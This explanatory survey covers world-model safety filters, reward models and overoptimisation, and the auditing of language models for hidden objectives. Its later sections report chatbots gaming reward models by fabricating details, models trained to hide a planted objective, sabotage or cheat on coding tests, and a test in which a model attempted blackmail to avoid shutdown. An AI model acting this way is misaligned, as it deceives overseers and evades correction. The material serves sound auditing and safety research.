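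Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a real robot lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained a DINO-WM world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. To produce an unsafe policy, they trained it on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. Over 15 runs each, this policy spilled sweets 73.4% of the time without the filter and 26.4% with it. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a second, well-trained policy, which lost only one Skittle with or without it.

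The filter was trained on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. It also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black tablecloth, but not with bags of Classic or Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar objects but the predictor had never learned how they move. If so, testing the classifier on still images of M&M's would not have revealed the problem.

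### Unfamiliar actions that look safe

A world model can also fail to predict a danger that is missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain forbidden area. The world model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place. A safety value learned from such predictions will be too high near that area.

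Their filter, UNISafe, adds a measure of how unsure the model is. Several extra predictors each output a bell curve for the next embedding, given the current embedding and the action. The uncertainty u is the spread of all their predictions combined minus their average individual spread, with both measured as entropy. Randomness that every predictor expects therefore cancels out, leaving mainly their disagreement. The filter then replaces ℓ(z) with

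min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. When u exceeds the threshold ε, this number is negative, so the filter treats the step as a failure however safe the predicted embedding looks. Seo and colleagues set ε from held-out recordings so that familiar steps rarely exceed it.

Taking the action into account in u makes UNISafe more accurate. In a driving test where the training data contained no failures, it classified states as safe or unsafe with 94% balanced accuracy. A version that measured only how familiar the predicted embedding was reached 77%, because wrong predictions often look like ordinary scenes. DINO-WM's adversarial plans were hard to detect for the same reason.

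Seo and colleagues also ran 1,000 trials in which a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

Some of the original filter's failures began with its own safety policy. V was too high for certain unfamiliar actions, and the safety policy proposed them because it had learned to maximise V. This is the same problem as an adversarial plan, but more serious because the robot has no fallback other than the safety policy.

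### When the predictors agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement reveals an error only if the predictors make different mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. All of UNISafe's predictors had learned the normal speed, so they agreed, and u stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Another filter, ACoFi, compares the safety value with an updated estimate computed one step later, but it gave no useful warning either because both numbers came from a value network trained on the same wrong model.

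Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted embedding with the one the encoder produces from the next real observation. The distances between the two set a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest V it can find within q of the next prediction. Suppose the predicted embedding has V = 0.5, V falls by 1 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the threshold is 0.15. With a radius of 0.1, the lowest value is 0.4, so the filter allows the action, but with a radius of 0.5 the lowest value is 0, so the filter blocks it. The radius tends to grow, up to a limit set from earlier recordings, when prediction errors exceed it too often, and to shrink when predictions are accurate.

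This method also gives an overseer an image to inspect. In a simulated task where an arm had to carry a globe past a vase, the researchers decoded the embedding with the lowest V into an image of the vase toppling. The image helps explain why the filter intervened, although Cao and Bansal caution that such an embedding may not correspond to anything physically possible.

When Cao and Bansal changed the timing of the model's steps or delayed its images in this task, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it classed so many states as unfamiliar. Their new filter completed the task more often. They also tested the filters on a real robot that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded successes and failures for 480 runs. When the tomato was jerked out of the dustpan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When the model received its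 images ten steps late, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

The new filter can respond to an error only after observing it. It starts with the largest allowed radius, but after a long run of accurate predictions, the first large error could cause an accident before the filter can respond.

### An obstacle missing from the embedding

Comparing predictions with later embeddings can't reveal an obstacle that the encoder leaves out of both. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in a simulated maze where a planner moves a ball towards a goal. They put a block, clearly visible in the camera images, in a random position. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

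The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on three different embeddings. They set each classifier's threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

| Embedding used by the filter | Scene pairs told apart | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
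| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the first accepted 15.3% of the hazards from the block. This didn't show in the overall rate, presumably because the walls caused most of the hazards. Someone checking a safety classifier should therefore count its errors separately for each kind of danger, and test it on pairs of scenes that differ only in that danger.

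A better classifier would not have fixed the first filter, because the two scenes in each pair had almost identical embeddings, much like the two aisles that the warehouse robot's encoder merged. The separate encoder worked better because it learned only from the safety labels and had its own access to the images. With the filter based on this encoder, the planner reached 72% of its reachable goals, the same as with no filter, and the share of episodes that ended in a collision with the block fell from 11% to 1%. With the filter based on the world model's own embedding, the planner reached only 39% of its reachable goals. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model.

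The 2% limit also applies only to hazards like those used to set the threshold, which came from random actions. Mootz and colleagues leave hazards from a planner's or policy's chosen actions to future work. In all four studies, the task policies and planners learned without the filter. If a developer trained a policy with the filter on, reward for finishing the task would favour any dangerous shortcut that the filter wrongly allowed.

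### Translating a latent plan into a sentence

A safety value compresses a predicted future into one number. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) describes Somniloquy, which turns a predicted future into a sentence before the agent acts. In one example, a household robot is bringing a glass of red wine. Knowing that it will "bring the wine" is not enough if its route crosses a new carpet, so the translation has to cover the expected states as well as the actions.

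Somniloquy adds a translator to DreamerV3. The translator is a transformer, the kind of network used for translating between languages. To train it, Barker and Leonetti wrote a program called a narrator, which describes what happened using the simulator's true states. The translator learns to produce the same description from a series of embeddings, so it doesn't need the narrator after training. Its errors also help train the encoder, which encourages the embedding to keep the information in the narrator's descriptions.

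DreamerV3 doesn't plan when it acts, so the plan translator's sentence is a forecast of what the policy will do and doesn't show how the agent chose its next action.

Barker and Leonetti tested the translations in two deterministic settings, a two-dimensional survival game called Crafter and a simulated kitchen. They translated a 16-step plan, carried it out, and compared the translation with the narrator's account of what happened. They scored the match with BLEU-4, which measures how many single words and runs of two, three and four words the two texts share. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Scores were consistently high in Crafter, and lower and more variable in the kitchen.

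A description can get a high BLEU-4 score despite a serious mistake. One wrong word in the middle of a 40-word description lowers the score only to about 0.93, even if that word is the dose of medicine a hospital robot is about to give. An overseer would learn more from separate error rates for important details, such as objects, amounts and places.

When outcomes are random, even a correct forecast may not match what happens next. Barker and Leonetti used a grid world with teleporters that sent the agent to one of several places at random. They translated 30 rollouts from the same starting state and compared how often each outcome appeared with its true probability. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a teleporter leads to two places with equal probability and the agent lands in the first in 21 of 30 translations,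 the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Even a perfect model and translator would average about 0.07 here, because 30 samples rarely split evenly. Barker and Leonetti conclude that the translations captured the true probabilities "somewhat accurately".

In both settings, a wrong sentence could come from the world model or the translator, and Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish between these causes. To separate them, one could let the agent act, encode the real observations and translate those embeddings. If the sentence is now right, the predictor probably caused the original mistake; otherwise, the fault lies in the translator or the encoder. This test would also show whether the translator, which learns from embeddings of recorded observations, works less well on predicted embeddings.

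### Using the translation as a reward

Somniloquy also lets people set a goal in words. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the first imagined step where the translation of the rollout so far contains the requested phrase, and 0 otherwise. Barker and Leonetti trained a world model on 50,000 random steps in a small grid world, without reward from the environment, and then froze it. Inside this model they trained four policies, one for each target: a red key, a blue ball, a green ball and a purple box.

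After 100 training updates, all four policies reached their goals every time in the real grid world. They learned about as well as policies trained with a reward head that had access to the true reward. A simpler version translated the whole rollout and always rewarded its last step, which slowed learning because it gave credit to steps after the agent had reached the goal.

A policy trained this way learns to produce embeddings that the translator describes with the right phrase. If the translator prints "red key" for an imagined state where the agent is not near the key, the policy can earn full reward by reaching that state, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited its simulator. The success rate inside the model would then look perfect. Barker and Leonetti ran trials in the real grid world, which would have exposed such a failure, and found none. But those trials covered only four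 goals in one fixed layout, so they provide little evidence about a larger world, where a policy could reach many more states that the translator might describe wrongly.

Phrase matching fails on a translation such as "the agent did not go to the red key", which contains "go to the red key", so the narrator's wording has to rule out such sentences. The reward also can't depend on anything the narrator leaves out. If the household robot's narrator describes rooms and objects but not floor coverings, the route over the new carpet and the route through the hallway can both earn the full reward for bringing the wine, and the owner won't learn from the translation that the robot plans to cross the carpet.

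## Language-model reward models and the audit of a model trained to exploit one

Somniloquy rewards an agent when the translation contains a set phrase, which works for a goal like reaching a red key. No set phrase marks an honest or helpful answer, so chatbot developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. People or another AI system compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores.

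### One score from a hidden state

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, its layers build up a list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last step turns that list into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace this last step with a single weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

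Here h is the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the answer, and w and b are learned during training. The hidden state is an embedding of the prompt and answer together, and the weighted sum is a reward head. Nadaf (2026) examined two public reward models in *reward-lens*. In one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 numbers.

Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

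P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that people choose A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer people chose. It is 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, so a less probable choice changes the weights more.

Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, so b cancels out. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, their choices don't determine how scores should compare across prompts. If a medical answer scores 5 and a poem scores 3, an inspector can't conclude that people would rate the medical answer higher.

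### How the score changes a chatbot

A developer can use the reward model at decision time, by having the chatbot write several answers and returning the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling, and the score then picks the answer much as PlaNet's reward head helps pick an action. More often, developers use the score only in training. They maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution, which real training approximates:

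new probability of y = original probability of y · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here y is an answer to prompt x, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90% of the time, with scores of 2 and 0.5 again. With β = 1, A's share rises to 33%, and with β = 3 it rises to 91%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, because Z cancels the increase.

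The trained chatbot's answers therefore depend on the original model's tendencies as well as on the reward. An inspector can examine the reward model to learn what training favoured. But, as with the maze agents, the reward alone doesn't determine which goal the chatbot learned, so the inspector has to examine the chatbot too.

### Why a weighted sum is still hard to read

The formula for r is as simple as those of the toy reward heads in the first section, but its weights are just as hard to interpret. Each of the 4,096 numbers can mix many features of the text, such as length, politeness and accuracy.

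Nadaf instead split the score according to where in the network it came from. Skywork's reward model has 32 layers, and each layer has two parts that add their output to the hidden state. The score is therefore an exact sum of 65 terms, one for each part and one for the initial embedding, plus b. To test whether the parts with the largest terms matter most, Nadaf swapped each part's activations between the preferred and rejected answers, reran the rest of the network and measured the change in score.

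Over about 695 pairs of answers per model, the size of a part's term did not predict the effect of the swap. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork's model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Suppose one part adds 1 to the score directly, and a later layer that reads its output adds another 4. Removing that part lowers the score by 5, although its term is only 1. Another part may add 3, but removing it has no effect if a later layer makes up the difference. Nadaf suggests that such backup pathways may explain the mismatch.

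ArmoRM computes 19 separate scores and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single w. By default, Nadaf's software uses the average of the 19 directions, which may differ from the weighted combination ArmoRM uses for a particular prompt.

Nadaf also applied w to the hidden states of earlier layers to see where the gap between preferred and rejected answers appears. In Skywork's model, the gap reached half its final size only after about 90% of the layers. The information behind the preference may be present much earlier, but in a form that w doesn't detect.

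### Ranking every one-word answer

Another approach is to leave the hidden state alone and look for the answers with the highest and lowest scores. There are too many long answers to try, but a computer can try every one-token answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this for ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

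The rankings differed widely, even between reward models from the same developer. One built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, and one built on Llama scored variants of "freedom" highest, although the developer had trained both on the same preference data. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how the ten models' rankings differed. The reward models also overrated common tokens and gave low scores to references to some groups of people, including Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers caused these low scores, because texts that people mark as harmful often mention these groups.

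Unlike a probe, a full ranking can reveal a bias that nobody thought to test for. But the ranking doesn't explain the scores, and it covers only one-token answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are over 16 billion possible two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers therefore used a search that doesn't check every possibility, and it produced similar patterns.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

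In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues investigated where the difference between "love" and "freedom" comes from, using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst. For the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern flipped, as it should if the scores reflect the words' meaning. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

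To see whether the difference was there before preference training, the researchers turned the earlier formula around. If a reward can turn one model into another, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities shows which reward would do it. They weighted each token's result by how often the two models would say it:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability in the first model and q its probability in the second. Suppose "freedom" has p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, which gives a score of about 0.63. A meaningless token with p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁹ has a larger log ratio, but its score is close to zero because neither model would ever say it. Going from Gemma to Llama, "freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairs of models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

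Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and stopped changing about a third of the way through training. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that was not enough for reward models built on a third base model, Qwen. So a developer can't tell from the preference data alone what a reward model favours.

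### Rewards built from named features

Since the hidden state mixes features, some researchers separate them before computing the reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, present SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states halfway through a Llama model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole sentences. SARM drops the later layers and computes

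r = sum over the features of zᵢ · wᵢ

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, their settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

In this design, no layers follow the features, so removing a feature from the sum changes the score by exactly zᵢ · wᵢ. Nadaf's problem therefore doesn't arise at the final step. Changing a feature's weight affects only the scores of answers where that feature is active. When the researchers changed the weights of a group of safety-related features, scores shifted as expected on the targeted data and hardly changed on the rest.

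The feature names are less certain than the arithmetic, because another language model, GPT-4o, wrote them after reading passages that activated each feature. It labelled one positively weighted feature as technical or analytical text, including calculations and programming. If an answer scores well because of this feature, an inspector can't tell from the name whether its calculations are correct. Wrong equations, stated confidently, might activate the feature as strongly as correct ones. A name can also be too broad or miss what the examples have in common, so an inspector who plans to change a weight should first test the feature on new passages.

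*SparseRM* (2025) builds a similar scorer from features of a Gemma model. For a test of truthfulness, it links four of the ten most prominent features directly to judging whether a statement is correct. One feature is labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks", and another concerns jokes and pranks. A joke feature may help the scorer on this test but also lower the scores of truthful answers that are funny.

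### When higher scores mean worse answers

A chatbot trained hard enough against a reward model can exploit that model's errors, as CEM exploited DINO-WM's predictor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured this early on. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the proxies. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell.

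For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the earlier one.) With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. At d = 7.4 it is back to zero, the original model's score, and beyond that training has made the answers worse than before.

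Later work found the same problem in methods that skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before training has gone through the data once.

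More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the possible gain rises by only about 41%. Allowing K to grow much beyond log M gives the chatbot room to exploit the proxy without room to improve. In their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

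These curves show how much quality a chatbot loses, but not which bad habits it learns. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots against two proxies that predicted preferences equally accurately but couldn't check facts. One proxy rewarded confident details, and in 97% to 100% of tests, chatbots trained on it invented details about things that don't exist. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and chatbots trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Across the experiments, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

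Someone who knew what each of these two reward models overrated could have guessed what the chatbots would do, even though an accuracy score could not have distinguished the models. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tries to make such guesses precise by forecasting how far, and in which direction, a chatbot's behavior will shift after a given change to its reward model. Such forecasts would help most with a design like SARM, where a developer can change one weight at a time.

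### Four teams and a hidden objective

In those experiments, researchers knew what the reward model overrated. An auditor who receives a finished chatbot may not know what errors the reward model made or whether the chatbot has learned to exploit them. Samuel Marks and colleagues created a test of this situation in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

Researchers trained a language model on the idea that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases in its answers while hiding that objective from users. The researchers then asked teams that did not know the objective to find it. They compared black-box access, which lets an auditor only send text and read the output, with white-box access, which also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals.

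*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One technique from the study, user persona sampling, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to keep its objective out of its replies, but it could still reveal what it had learned when writing as the user.

If a chatbot adds chocolate to banana bread, ordinary conversation might not reveal why. The chatbot may have seen many such recipes, or its reward model may have favoured chocolate without the chatbot representing that fact. Or the chatbot may add chocolate because it represents reward models as favouring it. To separate these explanations, an auditor could tell the chatbot about an invented reward-model bias, say for recipes with cinnamon, and check whether it starts adding cinnamon. Only the third explanation clearly predicts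 that it would.

The audit was a fair test of the teams because the researchers had planted the objective and knew the right answer. But this means it can't show how often auditors would find an objective that nobody planted. It's also hard to repeat, since a team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model again.

### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can begin each audit with no memory of earlier ones. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) paired a person with such an agent. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs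 to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence of how well an audit would work on a model like Marks and colleagues'.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, AuditBench, which contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. Every model was also trained not to disclose its behaviour when asked. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous because a real auditor would still have to find out which one.

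| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and prefilling makes the model's reply begin with words the auditor chose. The helper model writes many varied inputs for these tools. Without the helper, the tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. The agent never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

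White-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, helped with only some models. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, a method inspired by Marks and colleagues, and others from sample conversations. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with stronger training.

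A sparse autoencoder's features can point an auditor to a topic, but the auditor still has to work out what the model does with it. In one model with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, an auditing agent using ordinary chat exposed the opposition in only 1 of 16 runs. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which helped the agent ask the right questions and succeed in 8 runs. Text completion and prefilling, both black-box tools used with a helper, each succeeded in 15. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

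An audit may also fail for the simpler reason that the model doesn't clearly show its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 AuditBench models did. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in over half its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 passed. The paper's auditing method worked on all 7, but this doesn't show whether it would work on models whose behaviour is rarer or weaker.

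An audit's success also depends on how openly the model reasons. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases, for example about race or age, in models that answer clinical questions. An agent with only black-box tools did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools would be most valuable for the models that don't mention it, but their benefit varied. All three that the researchers tried helped the agent find biases about race, but one of them, steering, made it worse at finding biases about age.

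*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a cleaner success. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find what a set of reference features fails to explain in a new model. The researchers planted three objectives, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and the relevant feature ranked first in all six runs. But they ranked features by comparing transcripts where the model pursued the objective with transcripts where it didn't, and some of the top passages name the dessert. Someone who already had those transcripts could have found the dessert objective by reading them.

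### The words a model is ready to say

A newer tool tries to read concepts that a model hasn't put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state affects the final hidden state at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J for the layer. To read a hidden state h, they compute

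scores for all tokens = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own last step, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The top tokens are words that h makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context.

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. Suppose the last step uses the first coordinate for "reward" and the second for "water", but a middle layer stores them in the opposite order and later layers swap them back. If the middle-layer state is (0, 3), the logit lens applies the last step directly and gives "water". The J-lens first applies J, which swaps the coordinates to (3, 0), so the last step gives "reward".

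Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Marks and colleagues' model at the start of its replies and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens. Both words appeared consistently, even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". They appeared most often when a prompt, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, touched on one of the biases. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the planted objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the model with the objective.

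The comparison with the unplanted version makes it likely that the special training put these words there, but the researchers knew which words to look for. A blind auditor would have seen them listed among ordinary words such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and might have passed over them. The words also don't identify the objective. A model trained to resist biases in its reward might produce the same two words, and neither refers to chocolate or bottled water.

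A second model's developers first trained it on documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks, then by reinforcement learning on such tasks, where it learned to cheat. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". Many of these words already appeared after the training on documents, before reinforcement learning began. The lens may therefore partly reflect what a model has read, whether or not the model acts on it.

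Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether concepts found with the lens affect behaviour, in a scenario where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised a test. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore restrained the model in some runs, although in most runs it did not attempt blackmail even without that recognition. For the model with the hidden objective, the corresponding experiment would be to remove the directions for "reward" and "bias" and check whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes.

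The lens covers only concepts that the model can name with a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised behaviour may not use such concepts at all. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the method mathematically and concludes that it mostly reads a few concepts tied to the model's next few words. If so, the lens would be more likely to miss an objective that matters only much later in a conversation. Finding no hidden objective with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

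### Describing an activation in sentences

Expressing "add chocolate because the reward model favours it" takes a sentence rather than single words. A natural language autoencoder produces such sentences using two networks. As *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains, the first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both networks when the rebuilt activation points in nearly the same direction as the original.

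A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose the activation reflects a plan to add chocolate to banana bread for the sake of the reward model, but the description is that the model is adding it because the user likes chocolate. If the second network relies mainly on the words "banana bread" and "chocolate", it may rebuild the activation almost perfectly even though the description gets the reason wrong, and the reason is what an auditor needs.

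*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same distinction. In its experiments, a description could be matched to the correct activation out of 40 candidates 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance, so the descriptions contain a lot of information about the particular conversation. But the paper conjectures that they can't distinguish a true account of an activation from a fluent one with a single false claim, because training rewards only information that distinguishes one activation from another.

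In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested such descriptions on auditing tasks, including whether they reveal that a model was influenced by a misleading hint or made something up without saying so. Letting the networks use several layers and positions, and training them to make fewer false claims, improved the results. All the auditing scores rose early in training, but some fell when training continued. A developer who judged the networks only by reconstruction could train them past the point where they are most useful to an auditor.

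## LeCun's proposal for machines driven by explicit objectives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to build machines whose objectives are separate parts that people can write and check. In a chatbot, by contrast, an auditor has to look for objectives that training may have spread through billions of weights. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, describes the design and also proposes JEPA, the approach behind LeWorldModel.

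### Six modules

- **Perception** encodes the sensor readings into an estimate of the state of the world, s.
- **The world model** predicts how s will change under proposed actions and fills in what the sensors miss.
- **The cost module** turns a state into one number, which LeCun calls energy or discomfort. Lower is better.
- **The actor** searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
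- **The short-term memory** stores states and their costs.
- **The configurator** adjusts the other modules to the task at hand and sets subgoals.

The cost module has two parts, an intrinsic cost (IC) and a trainable cost (TC), also called the critic. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s)

People write the terms of the intrinsic cost, and training never changes them. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms that penalise excessive force on its body, dangerous heat and low battery, and a term that lowers the cost when people nearby are joyful. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as another example of what the intrinsic cost can penalise.

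The critic is a network that predicts the later intrinsic cost, so that the planner doesn't have to simulate the distant future. It has the same role as the value network in TD-MPC2. In the simplest version, the machine retrieves a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost it recorded δ steps later, and trains the critic to reduce

(IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ))²

If a robot has put its hand near a stove ten times and burned it twice, and each burn has a cost of 10, the critic's best prediction of the cost for that state is 2.

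### How the machine finds an action

The machine plans by model predictive control, as PlaNet does. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the cost module adds up C(s) over the states that the world model predicts, and the actor changes the actions to lower the total. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can compute which small change to the actions would lower the cost fastest. Suppose a plan consists of a single number, the speed a of a robot arm. The task cost is (a − 4)², and a guardrail adds w·a² to discourage speed near people. The slope of the total is

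2(a − 4) + 2wa

With w = 1 and a starting speed of 0, the slope is −8, so the actor raises the speed until it reaches a = 2, where the slope is zero. For any w, the search ends at 4/(1 + w), so raising w from 1 to 3 slows the arm from 2 to 1. Where the cost jumps or the actions are discrete, LeCun suggests other methods, such as tree search.

The world model can also predict several possible futures for one plan. Suppose plan P always costs 4, while plan Q costs 0 in nine futures out of ten and 30 in the tenth. Q has the lower average, 3, so a planner that minimises only the average cost chooses Q. LeCun suggests that the planner could also minimise its uncertainty about the cost. The standard deviation of Q's cost is 9, so if the planner adds a fifth of the standard deviation to each plan's average, Q's total rises to 4.8 while P's stays at 4, and the planner chooses P.

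Planning is slow, so LeCun proposes that the machine also train a policy to imitate the planner's choices. The policy lets the machine act immediately, in what he calls Mode-1. This mode uses neither the world model nor the cost module to choose an action, so a guardrail in the cost can affect the action only through the policy's training, unless engineers add a check before the machine acts.

### The case for safety

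In slides from a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) lists machines that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" among the aims of his approach. His slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University show a planner that would apply the task cost to the final predicted state and guardrail costs to the states along the way. This would correct a weakness of LeWorldModel, which scores only the final state.

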